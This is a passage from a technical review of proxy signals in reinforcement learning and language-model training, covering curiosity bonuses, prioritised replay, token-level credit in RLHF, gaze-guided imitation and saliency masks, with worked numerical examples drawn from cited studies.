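The experiments are more convincing. In one, the agent drives a car in a valley and can take an extra action that freezes the car and returns random readings. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training, averaged over five runs. One competing method, an ensemble, trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. The table shows five of the seven methods compared.

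| Method | Bins visited without noise (%) | Bins visited with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0 | 13.2 |

The drop from 90.9% to 12.8% is another case of the remote-control problem, because the agent's own action triggers the noise. Learning progress lost the least, but its six-point lead over the ensemble is smaller than the reported spread of ±14.6. Without noise, four of the six other methods covered more of the space than it did. In a three-room maze, learning progress ranked first in both noisy versions and a close second in the version without noise. Protecting against noise seems to reduce exploration somewhat when there is no noise, so it is worthwhile only if the designer expects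 noise.

Learning progress also doesn't test whether what the agent learns is useful. Suppose the television plays a long film instead of random images. Every scene becomes predictable after enough viewings, so the model keeps improving and the agent keeps earning the bonus until the model has memorised the film. Hindsight representations don't help either, because the film has no randomness to factor out.

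### A bonus as an estimate of what information is worth

Lidayan and colleagues start from the quantity that a curiosity bonus ought to track. They describe learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent's state includes both its physical situation *s* and the history *h* of everything it has observed. *V**(*s*, *h*) is the expected return of an agent that plans perfectly from there, taking into account what it will learn later. The value of information is then

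*V**(*s*, *h*) − *V**(*s*, *h*₀)

where *h*₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. Exploring an empty part of a maze has positive value by this definition, because it leaves a smaller area to search. Watching the television has none, whether it shows noise or a film, unless something on the screen helps with the task.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. There is a 10% chance that the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420, and moving to the bush permanently is worth 280 on average. Tasting the bush and returning if it is bare is worth 600. Many common learning algorithms treat their current estimates as fixed, so a caterpillar using one would compare only 420 with 280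 and stay on the weed. A bonus for trying new plants can make up for the value these algorithms leave out. On this account, a curiosity bonus is a designer's estimate of the value of information, and the random screen earns 3.4 nats even though its information is worth nothing.

BAMDP shaping gives such estimates the potential form that keeps a landmark bonus from changing the best policy. The potential Φ now depends on the agent's whole history up to step *t*:

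bonus = γΦ(*h*ₜ) − Φ(*h*ₜ₋₁)

Lidayan and colleagues prove two guarantees. When the designer is training a learning algorithm, meaning a procedure for exploring and adapting to new tasks, any potential of this form leaves the best algorithm unchanged. In the more usual case, where an agent learns a single policy for one task, the potential must also never fall and must have an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising. After that point the bonus barely affects how policies compare, so the policy that scores best with the bonus is close to the best without it. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, and shorter ones need a correction at the last step.

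Raw prediction error doesn't qualify as a potential in the single-policy case, because it rises when the agent watches television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues therefore replace it with two potentials. One is the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of observed transitions, lightly smoothed. The other is an ordinary potential over states, which measures how unfamiliar each state is to a model that stays fixed during an episode. Watching television can raise the first potential only until the model reaches its maximum accuracy. The second rewards the agent for arriving at the screen and takes that reward back when it leaves.

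The test used a row of eight positions with a reward at the far end. Near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between two neighbouring positions, so even a fully trained model predicts the result wrongly half the time. Once the ordinary curiosity bonus averaged about 1 per step of watching, the agent reliably settled in front of the television and earned almost no real reward. With the converted bonus, the agent found the far end sooner than an agent with no bonus and kept going there. The results are averages over 20 runs.

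The test favored the new bonus, however. Lidayan and colleagues wrote the familiarity model by hand, with an error of 0 at the start, 1 at the next three positions and 3 at the last four. The resulting potential guides the agent towards the reward, which a designer couldn't arrange in an unknown environment. The accuracy potential also helped on its own, so this guidance doesn't explain the whole improvement.

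The guarantee also covers only the end result of training. It rules out an agent that watches television forever, but sets no limit on how long the agent watches before the potential levels off. To keep the agent exploring after that, Lidayan and colleagues suggest occasionally replacing the fixed set of transitions, for instance with those the model predicts worst. If the television is playing a film, many of those transitions could be scenes from the film.

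## Can a signal distort learning without being rewarded?

A curiosity bonus draws agents to noise because it rewards surprise. Designers also use surprise to choose which stored experiences an agent trains on. This doesn't reward the agent for being surprised, but noise can still take up its training time and shift what it learns. A related problem arises when a designer divides one reward among the many words of a language model's answer.

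### How prioritised replay chooses what to study

Many agents record each step as a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. They store transitions in a replay buffer and later train on batches drawn from it. Drawing uniformly at random wastes training effort, because most transitions repeat what the agent has already learned. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) tested this on a task where one wrong action ends the episode and the agent gets a reward only after an unbroken run of right actions. They compared a learner that drew transitions at random with one that always replayed the transition that would most reduce its total error. The second learned exponentially faster.

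That learner needed hindsight that no real agent has. Schaul and colleagues therefore rank transitions by the size of their temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's estimate and the estimate that the next step suggests:

δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q* is the estimated value of an action in a state. Suppose an agent values an action at 5, receives no reward for it, and reaches a state it values at 8. With a discount factor of 0.95, the error δ is 0.95 × 8 − 5, or 2.6. The agent changes its estimate in proportion to δ, so a transition with no error leaves the estimate unchanged at that moment. Using the error takes no extra computation, because the learning rule already calculates it. Schaul and colleagues call it "a reasonable proxy" for how much the agent can learn from a transition.

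Always replaying the largest error works badly. One noisy reward can dominate, and a transition whose error happened to start small may never come up again, since the agent updates a priority only when it replays that transition. The method therefore draws transition *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^α / Σ *p*ₖ^α

where *p*ᵢ is |δᵢ| plus a small constant. Setting α to 0 gives uniform sampling, and setting it to 1 makes the probability proportional to the error.

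Drawing some transitions more often also changes the mix of experience that the estimates average over. To correct for this, the learner multiplies each update by a weight

*w*ᵢ = (1 / (*N*·*P*(*i*)))^β

where *N* is the number of stored transitions. At β = 1 the weights fully undo the change in the mix. Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. On 57 Atari games, the median score rose from 111% to 128% of the human level, and the agent learned about twice as fast.

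### What noise does to the samples and the estimates

The size of a temporal-difference error doesn't show whether more training can remove it. Suppose a buffer holds 90 transitions that the agent has nearly learned, each with an error of 0.1, and 10 from a coin toss that gives a reward of 1 or −1. The best estimate for the toss is 0, so each of those 10 transitions keeps an error of magnitude 1.

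| Setting | Samples spent on the coin toss | Share of total weight after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 10% | 10% |
| α = 1, no correction | 53% | 53% |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 31% | 20% |
| α = 0.6, β = 1 | 31% | 10% |

Full correction restores the toss to its proper weight, but the agent still uses 31% of its samples on something it can't learn. Schaul and colleagues foresaw this and suggested ranking transitions by how much their error had fallen since the last replay, similar to a learning-progress bonus. This didn't improve results in their preliminary tests, possibly because the games were nearly deterministic.

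Without full correction, noise can also bias the estimates themselves. Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) proved a result that helps explain how in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*. For supervised regression, sampling in proportion to the error and minimising the squared error gives the same expected update, up to a scaling factor, as sampling uniformly and minimising the cubed error. This is because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, and sampling in proportion to the error multiplies that gradient by the error's size, which gives the gradient of a cube.

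A squared loss is smallest at the average outcome, but a cubic loss gives more weight to outliers. A gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing has a true value of 1. With α = 1 and no correction, the estimate settles at 2.5. The rare payouts then have an error of 7.5 and the zero outcomes an error of 2.5, so payouts make up a quarter of the samples and the average sampled outcome is 2.5. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the estimate would settle at about 1.66, and it would reach the true value of 1 only when β reaches 1.

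Pan and colleagues also use the cubic loss to explain why prioritised replay learns quickly at first, but this explanation is less convincing. In their example, 1,000 data points all start with an error of 2, and descending the cubic loss reduces the total error to 570 sooner than descending the squared loss. But when all errors are equal, prioritised sampling is the same as uniform sampling and can't be faster. The scaling factor between descending the cubic loss and prioritised sampling is the average error, which accounts for the entire speed-up in this example.

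### What later experiments found

Pan and colleagues directly tested two limits of prioritised sampling, stale priorities and poor coverage. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, an agent that refreshed every priority after each update learned significantly better than one that refreshed only the transitions it had just replayed. Coverage matters because an agent can only prioritise what it has already stored. To test this limit, they fitted a curve that changes quickly in one half and slowly in the other. Prioritised sampling had a clear advantage on the full data set, but that advantage shrank considerably when they kept only 400 points.

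Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, asked whether noise was the main problem. They trained a second estimator to predict the average temporal-difference error in each state and used that prediction as the priority. For the coin toss the average is zero, so it no longer gets high priority. On a corridor of 50 states with a noisy reward at the end, this undid much of the damage that noise did to a stripped-down version of prioritised replay. The original version, which has correcting weights, also performed well.

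In these tests, the agent only had to predict the value of a fixed policy. When it had to choose its own actions, the benefit mostly disappeared. Panahi and colleagues ran each method 100 times on four small control tasks, including Mountain Car, and no prioritised version learned faster than uniform replay. Averaging the errors did seem to prevent some sudden collapses on a task with a heavily penalised cliff edge. Since uniform replay matched the prioritised versions even where there was little noise, noise is unlikely to be the main reason that prioritisation so often fails to help.

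Another possible reason is how neural networks generalise. When the stripped-down agent repeatedly replayed the rewarded step at the end of the corridor, its network seems to have raised its estimates for nearby states too, which would have created new errors and led to more replays of those states. Panahi and colleagues also recomputed old priorities every ten steps, but this didn't help with neural networks. This suggests that fresh priorities are not enough to beat uniform sampling. It doesn't contradict the Mountain Car result of Pan and colleagues, who had compared two forms of prioritised replay.

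Agents with continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, usually train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue that a large temporal-difference error on a transition often means the critic is wrong there. Training the critic on that transition may help, but the actor would be learning from an inaccurate value estimate. Their proof assumes that a perfect critic has no temporal-difference error on any transition, which isn't true when rewards are random. They train the critic on high-error transitions and the actor on low-error ones, with a shared portion drawn uniformly and a modified loss. They report that this method beat ordinary prioritised replay on every continuous-control task they tried.

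### One reward spread over many tokens

Language-model training has a similar problem within a single answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model (a network trained on human choices between answers) gives each finished answer one score. The answer may be hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the score doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's own attention weights. Their method, Attention Based Credit, takes the weights from the last layer and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. If token *t* has weight *a*ₜ and the answer scores *r*, the token receives

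*b* · *a*ₜ · *r*

and the last token receives an extra (1 − *b*) · *r*. The designer chooses *b* between 0 and 1. The rewards always add up to *r*, and training applies no discount, so every answer has the same return as before and the best policy stays the best. Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping. Strictly, their potential depends on the score of an answer the model hasn't finished writing, but equal totals are enough to preserve the optimum.

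On a task of writing positive film reviews, dividing the score among tokens by attention weight gave an average reward of 8.32 during training, compared with 7.21 when the whole score arrived at the end. Dividing the score equally did worst, at 6.60. On dialogue, attention weighting gave 6.55, an equal split gave 6.44, and a single score at the end gave 5.78, so most of the gain on that task came from spreading the reward and little from the attention weights.

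Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCAR* that attention was not designed to measure responsibility, and that last-layer attention leaves out processing in earlier layers. Attention weights are also never negative, so a harmful phrase in a good answer still earns positive credit. In one film review, Attention Based Credit gave much of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words.

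SCAR uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It blanks out parts of the answer, scores what remains, and credits each part with its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Suppose the reward model gives "not" alone −1, "bad" alone −4 and "not bad" 3. Adding "not" changes the score by −1 if it comes first and by 7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. The changes for "bad" are −4 and 4, so its value is 0. The two values add up to the phrase's score of 3.

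Cao and colleagues trained a model to summarise online posts and measured an average test reward of 4.35 for SCAR, 2.85 for Attention Based Credit and 1.60 for a single final reward. A language model judge chose SCAR's summaries over those from Attention Based Credit 60.3% of the time, so the improvement wasn't confined to the reward model's scores. However, SCAR takes a lot of compute. A thousand training steps took 48 GPU hours when it valued every token separately and 7 when it valued whole phrases. It also needs a reward model that gives sensible scores to text with gaps.

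Both methods keep each answer's total reward the same, but this doesn't guarantee that each update points the right way. PPO, the training algorithm in both papers, credits a token with the rewards that arrive from that token onwards, because a choice normally can't affect rewards already received. With these methods it can, because the earlier tokens' rewards depend on how the answer ends. Suppose the model has written "not" and is choosing between "good" and "bad". If "good" alone scores 4 and "not good" scores −3, the Shapley value of "good" is 1. When the whole score is divided by Shapley value, "good" earns more than "bad" at that step, although "not bad" is the better phrase by 6 points. Leaving part of the score at the end reduces the problem. The problem can't have been severe in these experiments, since training with either method raised the total reward.

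### When token signals stop being informative

Other methods leave the reward unchanged and multiply each token's update by a weight. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) compared three common kinds of weights, based on how improbable the token was, how much the model's uncertainty fell after it, and how far its probability had moved from the original model's. The comparison used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters.

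All three signals concentrated the credit on a small share of the tokens. The effective share of tokens, which is 100% when all weights are equal, fell to between 5% and 7%. In a 400-token answer, this is like dividing the credit among 20 to 29 tokens. Lafuente-Mercado's alternative, which weights each token by how much the added parameters change the model's internal state at that token, had an effective share of 33%.

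The better-spread weights didn't produce a better model. On 200 held-out mathematics problems, equal weights gave 62.0% accuracy, the fall in uncertainty 60.0%, the new method 59.0% and improbability 52.0%. With one model, one run per method and a sampling error of about 3.5 points on each score, the first three are indistinguishable. The explanation is also hard to test. Lafuente-Mercado predicts that LoRA will make the weights either nearly equal or very concentrated, so either pattern would fit it. The comparison also includes no fully trained model, so concentrated weights might be normal for these signals even without LoRA.

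A better formula alone cannot establish which tokens or actions deserve credit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, Zhang (2026) argues that learned critics and judges remain proxies unless someone checks them by intervention, which means restoring the situation before an action, substituting another action, and comparing the outcomes. With records alone, it can be unclear even whether the credit should be positive or negative. Suppose an agent uses tool A on half its tasks and tool B on the other half, and always succeeds. If the choice depended on something missing from the record, A might have worked on every task and B only on those where the agent used it, or the reverse, and the records would be identical in both cases.

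### When the agent fills its own buffer

Unlike a curiosity bonus, a priority adds nothing to the agent's return, so training does not directly reinforce actions for raising it. Priorities still affect which estimates improve first and, without full correction, their final values.

This separation is less clean in practice, because the agent's behaviour usually fills the buffer and its estimates guide that behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose between the gamble worth 1 and a safe action that always pays 1.5. With uniform replay, it learns to prefer the safe action. With α = 1 and no correction, it values the gamble at 2.5 and keeps taking it. The buffer fills with gambles, which keep their high priority because their errors never disappear. An observer could easily conclude that the agent was being rewarded for seeking noise.

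If the payoffs are reversed, so that the gamble loses 10 one time in ten, its true value is −1 but its estimate settles at −2.5. The agent will then accept a certain loss of 1.5 to avoid the gamble. A curiosity bonus would reward the surprise in both cases, whereas prioritised replay exaggerates rare outcomes, which attracts the agent to some kinds of noise and repels it from others. Full correction removes both effects.

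Attention Based Credit comes closer to creating a real incentive. Suppose an answer scores 10 with one ending and 6 with another, but the first ending receives 10% of the attention and the second receives 50%. If the whole score is distributed in proportion to attention, the endings receive rewards of 1 and 3. PPO then favours the worse ending because it draws more attention, even though the total reward still ranks the answers correctly.

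Schaul and colleagues also propose an extension that would make the priority itself a target. It would use how often the agent replays a transition as a rough measure of the transition's usefulness, and shift exploration settings, such as the share of random actions, towards those that produce more useful experience. In the buffer of 100 transitions with α = 0.6, the agent replays each coin toss about four times as often as each learned transition, so the adjustment would favour settings that lead to more coin tosses. The correcting weights wouldn't prevent this, because they change the size of an update and not the number of replays.

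## Does telling an agent where to look make its control more robust?

A replay priority influences which experiences an agent learns from. A designer can also mark which parts of each observation the agent should rely on, for example with a map of where people looked. Designers hope that an agent that relies on the right parts will keep working when the scene changes. Several experiments support this, although most of the gains are smaller than they appear from the headline figures, and few studies test what happens when the guidance is wrong.

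### A car that brakes because its brake light is on

The simplest way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning. A person performs the task, the designer records each observation *o* with the person's action *a*, and a network learns to predict the action. For *N* recorded pairs, the loss is

*L*_BC = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(π(*o*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. Nothing in this loss separates the reason for an action from something that merely accompanies it. A policy that relies on the accompaniment suffers from causal confusion.

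*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) adapts a driving example from Pim de Haan and colleagues. A camera inside the cab films a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the car brakes. The policy can learn to brake when the indicator is lit instead of when the traffic light is red.

Suppose the recording has 10,000 frames with 50 stops of 20 frames each, and the indicator shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A policy that copies the indicator is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver on 99% of frames. When the policy drives the car, it never starts to brake, because the indicator stays off until the car brakes.

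Small mistakes also compound. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe how a cloned policy drifts away from the demonstrations when it meets situations that differ from those it trained on. A policy can have either problem and still be highly accurate on recorded driving.

### Training a network on where people looked

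A driver approaching a junction looks at the traffic light and not at the indicator. An eye tracker can record this while the person drives, at no extra effort to them. Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, turn such recordings into a coverage-based gaze loss, or CGL. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a coarse grid of activations, which show how strongly the network responds to each part of the image. CGL rescales these activations into a map *f* that adds up to 1, does the same for the gaze map *g*, and computes

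*L*_CGL = Σ *g*ᵢ ln(*g*ᵢ / *f*ᵢ)

The full loss is (1 − α) times the cloning loss plus α times the gaze loss. If the person looked at only one of four equal regions, a network that responds equally to all four has a gaze loss of ln 4, or 1.39. If half of the network's activation is in the region the person looked at, the gaze loss falls to 0.69.

The term penalises a network for responding to things the person didn't look at, as well as for ignoring what they did look at, although Saran and Short describe it as doing only the latter. Because the activations add up to 1, any activation elsewhere leaves less for the regions the person looked at, and the loss reaches zero only when the two maps are identical.

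GABRIL uses the squared difference between the maps, averaged over the *M* pixels:

*L* = *L*_BC + λ · (1/*M*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)²

Its gaze map also includes fainter traces of gaze from earlier frames, because people remember what they have just seen, and from later frames, because people may soon look at something that already matters. Neither method needs an eye tracker after training.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy ignores misleading features if those features don't affect the person's gaze and everything the network extracts from the image can be reconstructed from the gaze map alone. A policy that met the second condition would be useless for driving, because people look at a traffic light whether it is red or green, so the gaze map doesn't show the color. The researchers acknowledge that a working policy needs more information than gaze contains, and GABRIL doesn't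 enforce the condition. Without that condition, the proof no longer guarantees that the policy ignores misleading features, since the extra information could include the indicator.

### What the percentages are relative to

Researchers usually test for causal confusion by printing the player's previous action on each image of an Atari game. Players often repeat an action for several frames, so the printed action predicts the next one, much as the indicator predicts braking.

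Saran and Short trained agents on 15 minutes of human play in each of 20 games. Without markers, CGL outscored plain cloning by an average of 95% per game. The median was 47%, and a 1,100% gain in *Montezuma's Revenge* raised the average. With markers, the average advantage was 571%. Most of that comes from *Hero*, where adding markers cut plain cloning's score from 13,255 points to 110 and CGL's from 19,023 to 10,038. The median advantage with markers was 49%, about the same as without them.

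A more direct measure is the share of its own unmarked score that each agent lost. The average loss was 34% for CGL and 48% for plain cloning, but the CGL average includes *Enduro*, where the CGL agent's score rose from 4 points to 8, a 98% gain. Without *Enduro*, the average losses are 41% and 47%. The CGL agent lost a smaller share than plain cloning in 11 games and a larger share in eight. CGL clearly improved play on this data, but the evidence that it reduced reliance on the marker is weak.

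Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL and several other methods on 15 games, with eight training runs per game. Each percentage below is the average change relative to plain cloning under the same conditions.

| Method | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | +13.0% | +27.1% |
| CGL | +1.4% | +0.8% |
| OREO (hides random objects during training, uses no gaze) | +13.0% | +11.3% |
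| ViSaRL (gaze map as an extra input) | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| GABRIL and OREO together | +21.9% | +29.3% |

CGL's benefit nearly disappeared in this retest. The researchers had recorded new demonstrations because plain cloning did badly on the older data set, so gaze may help more when the baseline is weak.

GABRIL provides better evidence that gaze guidance protects against the markers. In the published scores, adding markers lowered plain cloning's score by 30% on average and GABRIL's by 22%, and GABRIL lost the smaller share in 13 of the 15 games. OREO matched GABRIL without markers but not with them, which suggests that the gaze data gave some specific protection. That protection was far from complete. In *DemonAttack*, the markers reduced the guided agent's score from 1,123 points to 437, well below the 734 that plain cloning scored without markers.

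In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The comparison used one trained model per method, so part of the difference could be luck. The paper's abstract also lists improvements of 179% in Atari and 76% in driving, but these percentages are how much larger one gain is than another. For instance, a gain of 8.8% is 76% larger than a gain of 5%.

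### What a gaze map leaves out

Gaze is itself a proxy for relevance. Drivers look at billboards and passers-by, and they can keep track of a car in the next lane without looking straight at it. In Saran and Short's example from *Breakout*, a strong reinforcement learner relied on more of the screen than the gaze map covered. People viewing pictures on a screen also tend to look towards the centre whatever the picture shows, so a gaze loss may partly reward a network for responding to the middle of the image. Neither gaze study compares its maps with a fixed central blob.

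The recordings were also cleaner than a designer could expect elsewhere. In the data that Saran and Short used, the game paused at every frame until the player acted, so players had time to look at everything important. Banayeeanzade and colleagues told players to look only at the screen and discarded episodes in which players were distracted.

Saran and Short tested whether gaze gives the network more information than plain salience. In a variant of cloning that has to infer the player's actions from the images, they replaced the gaze maps with maps of what had just moved, which in many of these games is also what matters. With 300 minutes of play per game, gaze improved scores by 344% on average and motion by 213%. The gap comes from *Centipede*; across the other 16 games for which both changes can be calculated, gaze and motion each averaged 108%. With 15 minutes of play, gaze kept a small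 lead outside *Centipede*, at 131% to 112%.

Gains from extra network capacity can also be mistaken for a benefit of gaze. AGIL, an older method, adds a second pathway that processes a gaze-masked copy of the image. It beat plain cloning by 52% with 300 minutes of data, but it still beat it by 28% when Saran and Short gave the second pathway the unmasked image.

Even a perfect gaze map only gives locations. It doesn't specify that the network should use a traffic light's colour and ignore the shape of its housing. It also does little to reduce confusion over time. An agent that sees several frames at once can detect that the car is stationary and learn to keep it that way. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL isn't designed to address this temporal confusion.

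Both losses also act on the size of the activations, while later layers determine how much each activation affects the output. An activation of 0.01 at the dashboard indicator, multiplied by a weight of 100, has the same effect as an activation of 1 with a weight of 1. A network could therefore satisfy the gaze loss and still brake because of the indicator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues present GABRIL's activation maps as explanations of its decisions, but training pushed those maps to resemble human gaze, so the resemblance is little evidence of what the policy uses. Saran and Short recognise the problem and also measure how much the output changes when they blur each part of the image. The equivalent test for the car would be to switch the indicator on and off and see whether the braking changes.

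### Letting the agent choose its own pixels

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, do without human gaze. Their method, SGQN, trains a reinforcement learner that estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of action *a* given image *s*. It calculates how sensitive *Q* is to a small change in each pixel, which gives a saliency map, and keeps the most influential pixels as a mask *M*. A consistency term then penalises the agent if its estimate depends on the rest of the image:

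*L*_C = [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s* ⊙ *M*, *a*)]²

Here *s* ⊙ *M* is the image with every pixel outside the mask set to zero. If the agent estimates 10 from the full image and 7 from the masked one, the penalty is 9. A second term blends a random photograph into the image and trains the network to predict the original mask from the result:

*L*_SL = cross-entropy(predicted mask from the altered image, *M*)

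Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, always against the same background. In the hardest test, videos replaced the background, the ground and the shadows. SGQN averaged 748 points out of a possible 1,000, compared with 468 for the next best method and 125 for the same learner without SGQN's additions. SGQN lost about a fifth of its training-scene score in the new scenes, while the plain learner lost three quarters. Adding either term alone gave about 370 points, so much of the gain came from using both.

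This is good evidence that a saliency signal can protect control when the scene changes. But the training background never varied, so it gave no information about the right action. So the test shows that SGQN can ignore new distractions, which is easier than ignoring a cue that was useful in training. If the dashboard indicator had predicted high values during training, the agent's own saliency map would have highlighted it, the mask would have kept it, and the consistency term would have been satisfied. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good maps early in training.

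A saliency map can also miss something that drives the policy, because it measures the effect of small changes. Suppose the value estimate rises with the indicator's brightness until half brightness, then levels off. At full brightness, the map shows no sensitivity to the indicator, although switching it off would make the estimate much lower.

### Giving the most pressing need the best sensor

None of these experiments deliberately directed the agent to the wrong place. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) came close in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, with a simulated animal that must find food and water on a 6 × 6 grid. The animal uses active inference, a framework in which an agent keeps probabilities for the hidden state of its world and chooses actions it expects to lead to preferred observations.

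The agent senses hunger, thirst and suffocation, plus a fourth channel that carries no information. Each reading shows one of six levels. The precision κ of a channel is here the probability that its reading is correct, and each of the five wrong levels has probability (1 − κ)/5. The four precisions can add up to at most 2.60. The uniform agent gives every channel 0.65. The need-aligned agent gives 0.90 to the need it believes is most pressing and 0.567 to each of the other three channels. An anti-aligned agent gives the 0.90 to the least pressing need.

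| Allocation | Precision on the most pressing need | Share of episodes survived, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Need-aligned | 0.90 | 0.365–0.463 |
| Uniform | 0.65 | 0.158–0.240 |
| Anti-aligned | 0.567 | 0.108–0.181 |

The need-aligned agent survived 41.4% of its 60-step episodes and the uniform agent 19.9%, averaged over 11 layouts with 32 runs each. The anti-aligned agent did worse than the uniform one, so uneven precision didn't help by itself. An agent that always favoured hunger did as well as the need-aligned one on easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem. Tracking the changing need helped when the priority alternated between food and water.

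That ordering didn't hold in a variant with a more rigid prior, which makes the agent slower to learn what its readings mean. On three easy layouts, the need-aligned agent survived 90.5% of episodes. The anti-aligned agent, which pointed precision at the wrong need, survived 49.2%, and the uniform agent, which spread precision evenly, survived none.

Precision affects both what the agent believes about its body and how it compares plans. To separate the two effects, Grimbly and colleagues gave the planner uniform precisions and kept the need-aligned ones for the belief update. Survival fell by 20 percentage points, about half the benefit of need-aligned precisions. On five easy layouts, they instead gave the belief update uniform precisions and kept the need-aligned ones for the planner. The agent survived 86.5% of episodes, compared with 69.6% when both used need-aligned precisions, although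 the intervals overlapped. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come through planning.

The planning formula in the paper's supplement suggests why. The planner scores a plan by how closely its predicted readings match the preferred ones. If its model of the sensors is accurate, an improvement in one need changes the score in proportion to κ − (1 − κ)/5, where κ is the precision. This factor is 0.88 for the most pressing need, which has a precision of 0.90, and 0.48 for each of the others, which have a precision of 0.567. The planner therefore gives the most pressing need about 1.8 times as much weight as each of the others, so what the paper calls attention also changes the agent's priorities.

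These tests don't isolate the effect of learning. After 750 hunger readings, the need-aligned agent's model of the hunger sensor had an accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.30 for the uniform agent's. But the anti-aligned agent's model reached 0.52 with the least reliable hunger readings of the three, so more reliable readings can't fully explain the differences.

The larger limitation is that attention in this model improves the sensor. Raising κ makes the body's reading match the true level more often, whereas a gaze map or saliency mask adds nothing to the image and only changes how the network uses it.

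A follow-up, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this. It gave the agent three needs, any of which could be fatal, and measured how much of each 120-step episode the agent survived. Need-aligned precision raised the average fraction survived from 0.56 to 0.83. Survival still rose by 0.33 on six of the layouts when the sensors stayed uniform and only the agent's beliefs and plans used the need-aligned precisions. That agent treated readings that were right 65% of the time as if they were right 90% of the time. Such overconfidence can do harm, but here the extra weight on the urgent need may have made up for it.

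The results on the original layouts probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers had selected those layouts to distinguish agents that follow urgency from agents that don't. On 72 new layouts, selected without looking at how the methods performed, the average benefit of need-aligned precision was between 0.08 and 0.15.

Good allocation also couldn't make up for wrong beliefs about where the food was. In the first study, Grimbly and colleagues let food turn into poison as the agent stepped onto it. At the lowest rate of change, the need-aligned agent survived 55.7% of episodes and the uniform agent 22.2%. At the highest rate, a 10% chance per step onto food, the figures fell to 8.4% and 4.3%, so knowing that it was hungry helped the agent much less.

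### Robots working beside people

*Relevance-driven Decision Making for Safer and More Efficient Human Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Huang and Youcef-Toumi, 2024) uses relevance to decide which objects a robot should fetch and how it should move. The system gives a language model a list of the objects in a kitchen and those the person has already picked up, and the model predicts what the person is trying to do and which objects will matter next. This is too slow for real-time control, so it runs in a separate loop while a faster one tracks the person and steers the arm. The robot and the person divide the relevant objects to minimize the time until both have finished.

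To avoid collisions, the planner draws an imaginary ellipsoid from the person's hand to its predicted destination, and the robot steers away from the ellipsoid. The repulsion is weaker farther along the predicted path, where the hand will arrive later.

In tests on recordings of people making breakfast, the language model identified the person's goal with an accuracy of up to 0.90 and the relevant objects with an accuracy of up to 0.96. In simulation, the ellipsoid reduced collision cases by 63.76% and frames with a collision by 44.74%. The robot in the comparison also used relevance but had no ellipsoid, so these reductions measure the value of predicting the hand's movement, not the value of relevance. The headline results include no figure for time saved, although the paper's title mentions efficiency.

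A wrong prediction would also matter more here than in an Atari game. If the system expects the person to reach for the milk but they reach for the kettle, the ellipsoid covers the wrong path. The robot still avoids the hand's current position, because one end of the ellipsoid is always there, but it loses the early warning along the path the hand takes.

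## How do relevance scores decide what a language-model agent remembers?

Before each step of an agent built on a language model, a program scores the agent's stored texts and copies the top few into the model's prompt, which has room for only a small part of the store. The model does not receive the other texts, so it cannot fall back on them when the scores are poor, whereas a network trained with a poor gaze map still receives the whole image.

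### The score in Generative Agents

The best-known score comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a simulated village in which ChatGPT chose what each inhabitant did. It adds three components:

score = α₁·recency + α₂·importance + α₃·relevance

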